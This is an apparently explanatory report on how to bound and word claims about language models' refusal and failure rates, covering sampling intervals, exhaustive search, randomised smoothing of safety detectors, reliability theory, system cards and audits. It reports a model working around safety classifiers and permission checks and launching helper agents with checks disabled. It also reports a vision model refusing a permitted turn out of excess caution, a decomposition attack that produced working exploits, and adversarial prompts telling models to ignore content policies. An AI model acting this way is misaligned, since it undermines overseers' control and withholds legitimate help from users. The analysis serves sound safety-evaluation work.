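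Lumos runs the program n times and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval from the number of passes. Each conversation counts as one observation. The runs must be independent, so the grader can't carry anything over from one run to the next. The grader also must not change during the test.

The statistics are the same as for any random test, but the tester gains an exact definition of D, which other people can inspect, rerun or alter. The guarantee doesn't cover questions missing from the graph, and Srivastava's trigger models show how a model can pass every test drawn from D and still fail elsewhere.

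In a driving test from Lumos, Chaudhary and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images, 200 simulated road scenes in clear weather and 200 in heavy rain, and asked whether a right turn was possible. The road was never blocked, so the correct answer was always yes. At 95% confidence, the model answers correctly in 78% to 88% of the clear-weather scenes but only 3% to 10% of the rainy ones. They call this a critical safety failure, but in the example they print, the model advises against turning because of poor visibility, which looks more like excessive caution. The intervals are valid either way, but they measure how often the model gives the answer the tester chose.

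A test with one response per prompt estimates the average failure rate, not the share of prompts with a high p(x). *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measures that share. For each prompt, its program adds up the probabilities of the responses it has checked, which gives lower and upper limits on p(x). It classifies the prompt as risky if the lower limit is above 10%. The "distributional risk" is the share of prompts in D that the program would classify as risky.

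The researchers drew 300 prompts for each of three tasks: revealing email addresses, writing insecure code, and finishing a sentence in toxic language. Every prompt combined a request with an adversarial system prompt, such as an instruction to ignore content policies. These are the toxicity results:

| Model | Risky prompts out of 300 | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 13.8% to 22.8% | 12.7% to 24.4% |
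| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 25.8% to 36.6% | 24.3% to 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 83.0% to 90.9% | 81.6% to 91.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 89.5% to 95.6% | 88.3% to 96.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 90.3% to 96.1% | 89.1% to 96.7% |

The upper ends of these intervals limit only the share of prompts that BEAVER can prove risky. For Qwen3-4B, it proved 54 prompts risky and 142 safe, and could not decide the other 104. If all the undecided prompts count as risky, the upper limit at 95% confidence rises from 23% to about 58%.

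Checking 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes on one H100 GPU (two for the largest model). The toxicity distribution contains only 5,000 prompts, made by pairing each of 50 requests with 100 system prompts. At the reported speed, checking all of them would have taken under seven hours and made a confidence interval unnecessary.

### Every response to one prompt

When a tester uses ordinary sampling to bound p(x) for a single prompt, the lower bound stays at zero until a failure appears, and a model trained to refuse may never produce one.

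Nazeri and colleagues get a higher lower limit by looking for failures deliberately. They treat the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. If the search finds failing responses y₁ to yₖ, with probabilities P(y₁) to P(yₖ), then

p(x) ≥ P(y₁) + P(y₂) + … + P(yₖ).

Any failing responses that the search missed can only add to the true probability of failure. Once the grader marks a partial response as a failure, every continuation of it also counts as a failure, so the search can add the probability of all of them at once.

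Nazeri and colleagues guide the search by comparing the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. They first explore the branches that are both fairly probable and similar to the harmful examples. If this guidance is poor, the bound will be lower than it could have been but still correct. The importance-sampling estimates described earlier, by contrast, can be too high.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens at temperature 1.0, ordinary sampling gave an interval from 0 to 5.2%. The guided search, with the same budget, gave a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.4 million. Each experiment covered several settings and took about an hour on one H100.

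The experiment graded responses by checking them against a list of three chemical names. One flagged response listed the explosive, under another name, as one of its own ingredients. The bound is therefore rigorous for how often certain words appear, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model gives usable help.

A lower bound can refute a safety claim but can't support one. If a developer claims that p(x) is at most one in ten million, a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ proves the claim false. If the developer claims only that it is at most one in a million, the same bound doesn't show whether the claim is true, because the true value could be 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ or 50%. Nazeri and colleagues write that the harmful responses they found show the model "cannot be certified for safety", but this is true only for tolerances below their bound.

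To support a safety claim, the tester needs an upper limit on p(x), and so has to account for the harmless responses as well. BEAVER does this. It repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished response, and passes each finished one to the grader. In a small example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a model turns a request to list files into a computer command, and any command that deletes files or changes their permissions counts as a failure. After running the model eight times, BEAVER has sorted the probability like this:

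- Harmless responses: 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.58
- Failing responses: 0.09
- Responses not yet checked: 0.33

The failure probability is at least 0.09. It is at most 0.09 + 0.33 = 0.42, which would be the true value if every unchecked response failed. These limits need no confidence level, because the program adds up known probabilities and samples nothing. (In practice, rounding in the model's computations caused two identical runs to classify 3 to 6 prompts out of 300 differently.)

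Wadhwa and colleagues also tested their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, with two models. With about the same budget, it proved 51 of the 200 cases risky and none safe, while BEAVER proved 92 risky and 43 safe. The comparison used a 10% threshold, which suits BEAVER better than a method designed to find failures as rare as one in a million.

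Reliable refusals are hard to certify. Wadhwa and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 301 cases, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxicity prompt. BEAVER could certify only one of the answers that followed as safe, proved nine risky, and left 291 undecided. The model could phrase its refusal in many ways, each too improbable for BEAVER to reach.

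"Safe" in that experiment meant only that p(x) was at most 10%. To establish a bound of one in a million, BEAVER would have to confirm that harmless responses account for at least 99.9999% of the probability. With Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, making the search ten times finer took seven times as much computation and reduced the average unchecked probability from 22% to 18%. Responses in that task were at most 32 tokens long, and longer responses would give the search many more branches to check.

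The limits also depend on how the software samples tokens. At a temperature of 1, BEAVER classified 103 of the 300 insecure-code prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 53 as safe. When the software always picked the likeliest token, 85 were risky and 215 were safe. Chaudhary and colleagues found a similar gap when they combined Lumos with BEAVER to test for leaks of private email addresses. For Qwen3-4B, the limits on the average probability of a leak were 24% and 48%. A test that took one response per prompt under the model's default settings gave 1% to 6%. (The first pair averages the limits for ten prompt distributions, each calculated at 95% confidence, so the averages do not automatically have 95% confidence themselves.)

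### Every small change to one prompt

A certificate for one prompt does not cover a version with two tokens changed. A 20-token prompt has about 2 trillion such versions if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, which is too many to check one at a time. Randomised smoothing, a technique first developed for image classifiers, can cover all of them at once.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, apply it to a safety detector, a language model that labels incoming prompts as safe or unsafe. Their method makes many copies of a prompt and hides each token in each copy independently with probability β. Another model fills in the hidden tokens, and the detector labels the result. Let g(x) be the share of these copies of prompt x that the detector labels unsafe. The smoothed detector flags x if g(x) is at least a threshold τ.

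Now suppose an attacker changes d tokens of x to make a new prompt x′. With probability βᵈ, the noise hides all d of those positions. The two prompts then look the same, so the detector treats them alike. In the worst case for the defender, the detector labels x′ safe whenever even one changed token stays visible. Those copies make up 1 − βᵈ of the total, so they can account for at most that much of g(x). Therefore

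g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ).

This holds for every possible choice of the d changed tokens. If β is 0.1 and the detector labels 99.99% of the original prompt's noisy copies unsafe, the guarantee weakens quickly:

| Tokens changed (d) | Chance that the noise hides them all | Guaranteed share of copies labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.99% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0% |

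With a threshold of 50%, the certificate would not cover even a single change, and raising the threshold to 10% from the value Chen and colleagues used reduced the average number of changes covered to zero. They set the threshold, τ, at 0.0046%, so the smoothed detector flags a prompt if about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks unsafe. They chose this value by making 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of harmless prompts. If the detector labels none of a prompt's copies unsafe, the 99% upper bound on the share it would label unsafe is 4.6/100,000, or 0.0046%. They did not check the threshold on a separate set of harmless prompts, so the rate of false alarms in use is unknown.

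With this low threshold and GPT-4o as the detector, the certificates cover an average of 2.00 changed tokens, or 2.02 if the noise replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them. For an attacker who can change only the later part of a prompt, the researchers left the first ten tokens free of noise, added padding at the end and raised β to 0.25. With Llama-3-8B as the detector, the certificates then cover an average of 6.57 changed tokens, or 6.41 with random replacement. These changes are substitutions within the padded text, so the result doesn't cover an added suffix of any length.

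For each configuration, the researchers made a million noisy copies of each of 50 harmful prompts to estimate g(x), with 99% confidence for each prompt. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 processors. Using the smoothed detector would also take a lot of computation. When g(x′) is exactly at the threshold, an operator would need about 65,000 noisy copies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one labelled unsafe, and would have to make that many for every prompt a user sends. With just one noisy copy per prompt, the operator would be guaranteed only a 0.0046% chance of flagging the altered prompt.

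The certificate covers only the detector, not the responses of the language model behind it. In principle, the same method could certify those responses, with g(x) as the share of noisy copies that get a safe response. But even if that share were 100%, at a β of 0.25 the formula would guarantee only 6.25% safe responses after two changed tokens. Chen and colleagues show that no one can improve this kind of bound using g(x) alone, so a stronger certificate would need more information about how the model works.

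### Why rewordings stay outside

A rewording can change far more than two tokens. The rewrite of the xenophobia prompt quoted earlier replaced four words, and a translation can replace every token. If all 20 tokens of a prompt change and β is 0.1, the chance that the noise hides them all is one in 10²⁰, so the guarantee is practically worthless. The certificate also doesn't cover adding or removing a word, because the calculation compares the two prompts position by position.

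Counting changed tokens is also a poor measure of meaning, so a larger certified distance is not always better. Adding "do not answer this question" to a request for bomb-making instructions led one of Chen and colleagues' detectors to label it safe, which is arguably correct. The researchers also judged how many tokens they would have to remove from each harmful prompt before its harmful intent disappeared, and the average was about three. They thought a prompt could lose an average of 2.12 tokens and still be harmful, but with GPT-4o filling in the gaps, the average certified distance rose to 2.76. They suggest that GPT-4o was reconstructing harmful requests after the harmful words had been removed.

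To certify every wording of a request, someone would have to define the set of wordings mathematically. No agreed definition of "same meaning" exists, and people often can't decide whether two particular wordings mean the same thing, as Moshood and colleagues' reviewers found. A researcher could use a fixed list of synonyms, but the certificate wouldn't cover any phrase not on the list. A program that decides whether two prompts mean the same thing would also give a definite set, but the set would wrongly include or omit prompts wherever the program made a mistake.

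Even with a definition, someone would still have to prove that the model refuses every wording in the set. Some methods can prove properties of smaller neural networks from their internal calculations, but Chaudhary and colleagues argue that these methods do not scale to modern language models and lose too much precision.

All the certificates below also depend on the grader or detector that labels the text:

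| Certificate | Range | Guarantee | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumos interval, Chaudhary and colleagues | Prompts that a stated program generates | The average failure rate is within an interval, at a stated confidence | Prompts the program can't generate or generates in different proportions from users; the worst prompt |
| Distributional risk, Wadhwa and colleagues | Prompts drawn from a stated distribution | At least a stated share have p(x) above 10%, at 95% or 99% confidence | Undecided prompts; other distributions; other sampling settings |
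| BEAVER on one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues | Every response to that prompt, up to a maximum length | Lower and upper limits on p(x), with no confidence level needed | Every other prompt; longer responses; other sampling settings |
| Guided search, Nazeri and colleagues | Every response to one prompt, up to a maximum length | p(x) is at least a stated value | Any upper limit on p(x); every other prompt |
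| Randomised smoothing, Chen and colleagues | Every prompt that differs from a given one in at most d tokens | The smoothed detector still flags the prompt, at 99% confidence for each original prompt | Added or removed tokens; most paraphrases; the language model's own responses |

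## What other evidence can support a refusal claim, and how should the claim be worded?

A developer who can't test or certify every wording may have other reasons to expect refusals. For example, the same training may have worked on earlier models, or a separate filter may check every prompt. Littlewood and Strigini examined similar reasons for trusting software in critical roles, such as controlling aircraft or shutting down nuclear reactors. A short test can support a claim of extreme reliability only if the observer already has a strong prior belief in it, and they asked whether any of these reasons could justify that belief. They concluded that each reason helps a little, but that even together the reasons fall well short of justifying it.

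### The developer's track record

Suppose a developer has used the same refusal training on n earlier models, and every one of them met its target. Littlewood and Strigini treat each model as an independent trial with the same unknown chance p of success. If every value of p is equally plausible at the start, then after n successes p has density (n + 1)pⁿ, and the chance that the next model also succeeds is

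∫₀¹ p · (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

After five successes this is 6/7, or 86%. After ten it is 92%, and it takes 98 successes in a row to reach 99%.

Even these figures are probably optimistic. The developer has to know that the earlier models met the target, and if the target was one failure in a million, each model needed about 3 million test prompts without a failure or a very long record in use. The formula also applies only if the new model is drawn from the same population as the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a measure of how similar two programs are, so nobody can say how much one program's record should count as evidence about another.

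A new model may not refuse as reliably as its predecessors. Earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused even with the separate biological filters switched off, but the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused in SecureBio's benchmark. Anthropic's figures also fell between releases, with Claude Fable 5.1 having the lowest harmless response rate of the five recent Claude models that Anthropic compared through the API.

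The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. It still calls for evidence about process, for the narrower purpose of showing that the program in use is the one that people tested. This matters for language models because a developer may produce several variants in the weeks before a release.

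### A filter behind the model

Many developers add a second layer of protection. Anthropic says that for biology, Claude Fable 5 uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to look for prohibited requests and harmful output. When a classifier flags either, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so can give less help to someone with bad intentions.

Like the redundant programs described earlier, a model and its filter may fail together more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason why this can happen even if separate teams build the two layers without ever speaking to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, and an input that defeats one layer is more likely to be a hard one. Let r(x) be the chance that the filter misses prompt x, and suppose that for any given prompt the two layers fail independently. Then, averaging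 over D,

chance that both fail = mean of p(x) · r(x) = (mean of p) · (mean of r) + Cov(p, r).

The covariance, Cov(p, r), is positive if the same prompts tend to be hard for both layers. Suppose 1% of harmful prompts are hard. The model fails on 10% of these, the filter misses 10% of them, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each layer then has an average failure rate of one in a thousand. Multiplying the averages gives one in a million, but the true rate is

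0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. A developer can push the covariance down by training the filter on prompts that get past the model.

Splitting up a task is one way to make prompts that are hard for both layers. Trajectory Labs, a company working for Anthropic, attacked Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. But in ten sessions, the testers asked only for small pieces of work that Anthropic's policy allows, and never showed the model the target. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models would have produced similar pieces, so it may be unfair to count these sessions as failures. Still, another filter that judges one request at a time would not have helped.

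Testing the layers separately can reveal a failed layer that a test of the whole product hides. Someone who tested the early GPT-6.2 Astra only with its full production safeguards would have recorded perfect refusal on SecureBio's benchmark and wrongly concluded that two layers were working.

### What a proof can add

Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with relying on mathematical proof. First, people and programs make mistakes in proofs, and an assessor who learned that a proof was wrong would not know whether the true failure rate was very low or very high. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem. The second, more basic problem is that a proof concerns a formal description of a system, and the real system may not match it.

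The mismatch is severe for refusals because nobody has a formal definition of harmful help. The ordinary code around the model is a better subject for proof. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of proving that a system produces a certain output only if two of its modules agree. A developer might prove that no response reaches a user until the filter has passed it. This would rule out a software fault that lets responses skip the filter, but it would not show what the filter misses.

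Proof could do more if one layer were simple enough to be perfect. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, studies systems with two layers in which an assessor has some confidence that one of them will never fail. The attraction is that the assessor no longer needs the two layers to fail independently. If the filter is perfect, nothing harmful gets through. If it isn't, the worst case is that it misses every prompt on which the model fails. Suppose the model fails once in a thousand prompts and the assessor is 90% sure that the filter is perfect. As long as the doubt about the filter has nothing to do with the model's failure rate, the chance of a failure getting through is at most

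0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.

Zhao says that perfection is possible for sufficiently simple software, but a trained classifier is not that simple. A filter that blocked every prompt on a subject might come closer to perfection, but it would also turn away students and doctors. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

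### How much doubt a claim can bear

In the early 1990s, British regulators had to decide whether to trust the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ per demand. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ based on the development process and analysis of the code, and later testing supported the figure.

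At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident of a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, they could claim the weaker figure of 10⁻³ and treat it as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when this reasoning is justified.

Suppose an assessor believes, with doubt x, that the failure rate is below y. In other words, the assessor gives probability 1 − x to rates below y and probability x to higher ones, and has nothing more to say. As with the updated model discussed earlier, the most cautious reading puts the rate at exactly y in the first case and at 1 in the second. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

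(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy.

For y = 10⁻⁴ and a target of 10⁻³, the largest doubt the assessor can afford is

x = (0.001 − 0.0001)/(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009.

So the assessor needs to be 99.91% confident in a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ to claim 10⁻³. Even someone who is 99% confident can claim only about 1%, because the result can't be lower than the doubt, x, however small y is. To claim one failure in a million this way, a developer who started from a belief in one in ten million would need a doubt below one in a million.

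Here too, a few clean tests help a lot. Bishop and colleagues prove that the most cautious belief still puts probability 1 − x on y, but now puts the other x on some rate z between y and 1. After n clean tests, the chance that the next one fails is

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx],

and the assessor uses the z that makes this largest. A low z does little damage, while a high z is hard to square with the clean tests, so the worst value lies in between. For 300 clean prompts it is about 0.3% to 0.4%. With y = 10⁻⁴, the formula gives:

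| Doubt that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ | Cautious failure probability before testing | After 300 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.011% |
| 10% | 10.01% | 0.023% |
| 50% | 50.01% | 0.10% |

These figures are much smaller than the 1% from the rule of three, but they give the chance that the next prompt fails according to someone who already thought a rate below 10⁻⁴ quite likely. Bishop and colleagues also warn against using the cautious figure to calculate the chance of no failures in many future demands, because the belief that gives the worst result for one demand may not give the worst result for a million. The result can't fall below y, however many tests are run without a failure, so an assessor who wants a lower figure also has to state a belief about lower rates.

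The formula can also combine a track record with a test. Ten successful predecessors leave a doubt of 1/12 that the new model meets its target. If the target is one failure in a million prompts, 300 clean prompts bring the cautious probability of failure down to about 110 in a million, still far above the target. About 33,000 clean prompts would bring it down to 2 in a million. Testing alone would need considerably more prompts, so Littlewood and Strigini were perhaps a little too pessimistic about combining evidence. But this result depends on knowing that all ten predecessors failed less than once in a million prompts, and on the new model being like them.

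### Evidence that arrives after release

Once people are using a model, the developer no longer has to guess the operational profile and has far more prompts to examine than any test supplies. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers, worked around broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, so a sample of 300 would have had at most a 3% chance of including one.

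Monitoring can miss failures, though. Someone who gets harmful help is unlikely to report it, so the developer depends on an automated search of the logs, which can miss strange wordings. Suppose the search finds a million harmful queries, and the model refused all of them. The upper bound on the failure rate is then three in a million, but only for queries that the search can recognise. If the search misses 1% of harmful queries, the overall failure rate could be about 1%, because the model may be complying with every query the search misses.

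The evidence also comes too late to inform the decision to release, and the public bears the risk while it accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini thought that developers might well achieve extreme reliability but be unable to know it until after very extensive use.

A staged release lets a developer stop after the first failure, when few people have used the model, provided that somebody notices the failure and that a single failure is not already a catastrophe. Suppose a developer with 300 clean test prompts lets the number of harmful queries double at each stage, as long as no failure appears. It takes 12 stages to reach a million queries. Under the uniform prior, each stage has about an even chance of producing a failure. The chance of getting through all 12 without one is 0.03%, the same as if the developer had released the model to everyone at once, so staging doesn't make the model itself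 any safer.

The users in an early stage must also resemble those who come later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a release in which everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This limits who can misuse Mythos, the less restricted version. But vetted researchers are unlikely to send the prompts that a criminal would, so a clean record among them is weak evidence about how the model would respond to the public.

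Aircraft makers and others have built trust over decades by changing a design in small steps and keeping each version in service long enough to collect a convincing record. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this approach carries over well to software, where some large systems have reached a point at which the next fix was as likely to make things worse as better. AI companies also replace their models too quickly for it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 69 days after publishing the system card for Fable 5.1. If users sent 10 million harmful queries a year, each version would receive about 1.9 million in that time. A perfect record on those queries would support an upper bound of 1.6 in a million on the model's failure rate, but the developer would already have replaced the model.

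### What system cards report

To turn a published refusal rate into a bound, a reader needs the number of independent prompts, their source, the number of responses to each, the confidence level of any interval, and the share of failures that the grader misses. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 supplies some of this. It gives the harmless response rate through the programming interface as 94.67% ± 0.73%, but the table leaves out the number of prompts and the confidence level. (For its methods, Anthropic refers readers to the earlier card for Claude Opus 5.)

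The width of an interval normally gives a clue to the sample size. If ±0.73% is a 95% interval from the bell-curve formula, and the responses are independent, the number of responses is about

1.96² × 0.9467 × 0.0533/0.0073² ≈ 3,600.

The same calculation for Claude Opus 5, at 96.34% ± 0.16%, gives about 53,000. Giving one model almost fifteen times as many prompts as another in the same comparison would be odd. Perhaps Anthropic collected more responses per prompt for the older model, or perhaps the intervals measure something else, such as how much scores vary between prompts. If the 53,000 are responses to only a few thousand prompts, they are much weaker evidence about new prompts than responses to 53,000 separate prompts would be.

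An overall percentage can also hide a large change in one area. Anthropic says that most of the 1.67-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from prompts about illegal drugs. If the 16 policy areas count equally, a drop of at least 13 points on drug prompts is needed to account for more than half of that gap. A service whose users often ask about drugs would see a difference much larger than 1.67 points.

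The child safety results show that bell-curve intervals work poorly near 100%. Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% ± 0.15%, so its interval extends to 100.05%. Opus 5 scored 100%, and the table gives no interval for it. A reader could have applied the rule of three to that score if the table had included the number of prompts.

Anthropic gives more detail about its new test of influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens on social media. Policy experts wrote 16 scenarios, and another Claude model played the user in ten conversations for each, for a total of 160. If a model behaved well in all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.9% if the conversations were independent, and 17% if the ten conversations in a scenario always turned out alike. Either bound would apply only to a hypothetical population of similar scenarios, because the experts did not sample the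 16 from real use.

Some of the outside attacks are the easiest results in the card to interpret, because the reader knows the attacker, the number of attempts and the number of successes. The company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and 100 queries that could serve good or bad purposes. The attacker got useful information for none of the harmful queries and two of the others. This gives an upper bound of 3% on that attacker's success rate for harmful queries like those 100.

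OpenAI puts its refusal results under the heading "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts" in both the GPT-6 Astra card and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Readers can use such results to compare models, but only within a single card. Anthropic notes that its scores for older models differ from those in previous cards because it keeps updating its tests.

### What auditors could check

Outside auditors may soon ask for the missing details. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, under voluntary commitments to the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An Illinois law requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

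A duty to hire an auditor doesn't settle how many prompts are enough or what confidence level a refusal claim needs. Older industries have often left such questions open too. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guidelines for airliner software, which call for good practice and documentation but set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could show with enough confidence that a program met one. Bishop and colleagues found that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-critical electronics, set levels of failure probability without specifying how confident anyone had to be that a system met them.

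An auditor can check whether a claim follows from its evidence. The National Research Council suggests that the case for a system should be clear enough for a reviewer to check at no more than a tenth of the cost of preparing it. It also says that every claim should state the property being claimed, the assumptions about the system's environment, and the level of reliability.

### Two ways to report 300 refusals

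Suppose a model has refused all 300 prompts in a random test. A developer might announce:

> Testing shows with 95% certainty that our model refuses at least 99% of harmful requests, however users phrase them.

A version that the evidence supports is longer:

> Reviewers identified 40,000 English prompts in our October logs as harmful. In December we drew 300 of these independently at random and sent each one once to version 4.3, with the system prompt, filter and temperature that users get. We had not used these prompts to train or choose the model. Our grader flagged no failures. In a separate check, it had caught all 50 known failures. At 95% confidence, the average failure rate on the 40,000 prompts is at most 1.3%. Individual prompts may have higher failure rates. The result does not cover other languages, later versions, or people who search for a wording that works.

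Each change corrects a particular mistake:

| Overstated claim | Supported claim | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "our model" | Version 4.3, with its system prompt, filter and temperature | A different configuration can have a very different failure rate |
| "harmful requests" | 40,000 English prompts from October's logs | The bound covers only the prompts that the tester could have drawn |
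| "refuses at least 99%" | An average failure rate of at most 1.3% | The grader may miss up to about 7% of failures, even after catching all 50 |
| "with 95% certainty" | "At 95% confidence" | The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, and a probability for this model would need a prior |
| "however users phrase them" | No limit for single prompts or for people who search | An average says almost nothing about the worst wording |
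| No mention of training | "We had not used these prompts to train or choose the model" | A model can learn to pass a test that it has already seen |

If the developer has other evidence, it belongs in a separate sentence. The developer could write, "Because of the results for earlier models and separate tests of the filter, our assessors are 90% confident that the average failure rate on these prompts is below 0.01%." Readers who share that belief and trust the grader completely can use Bishop and colleagues' formula to conclude that the chance of failure on the next prompt is at most 0.023%. Readers who don't share it can still use the 1.3% figure.
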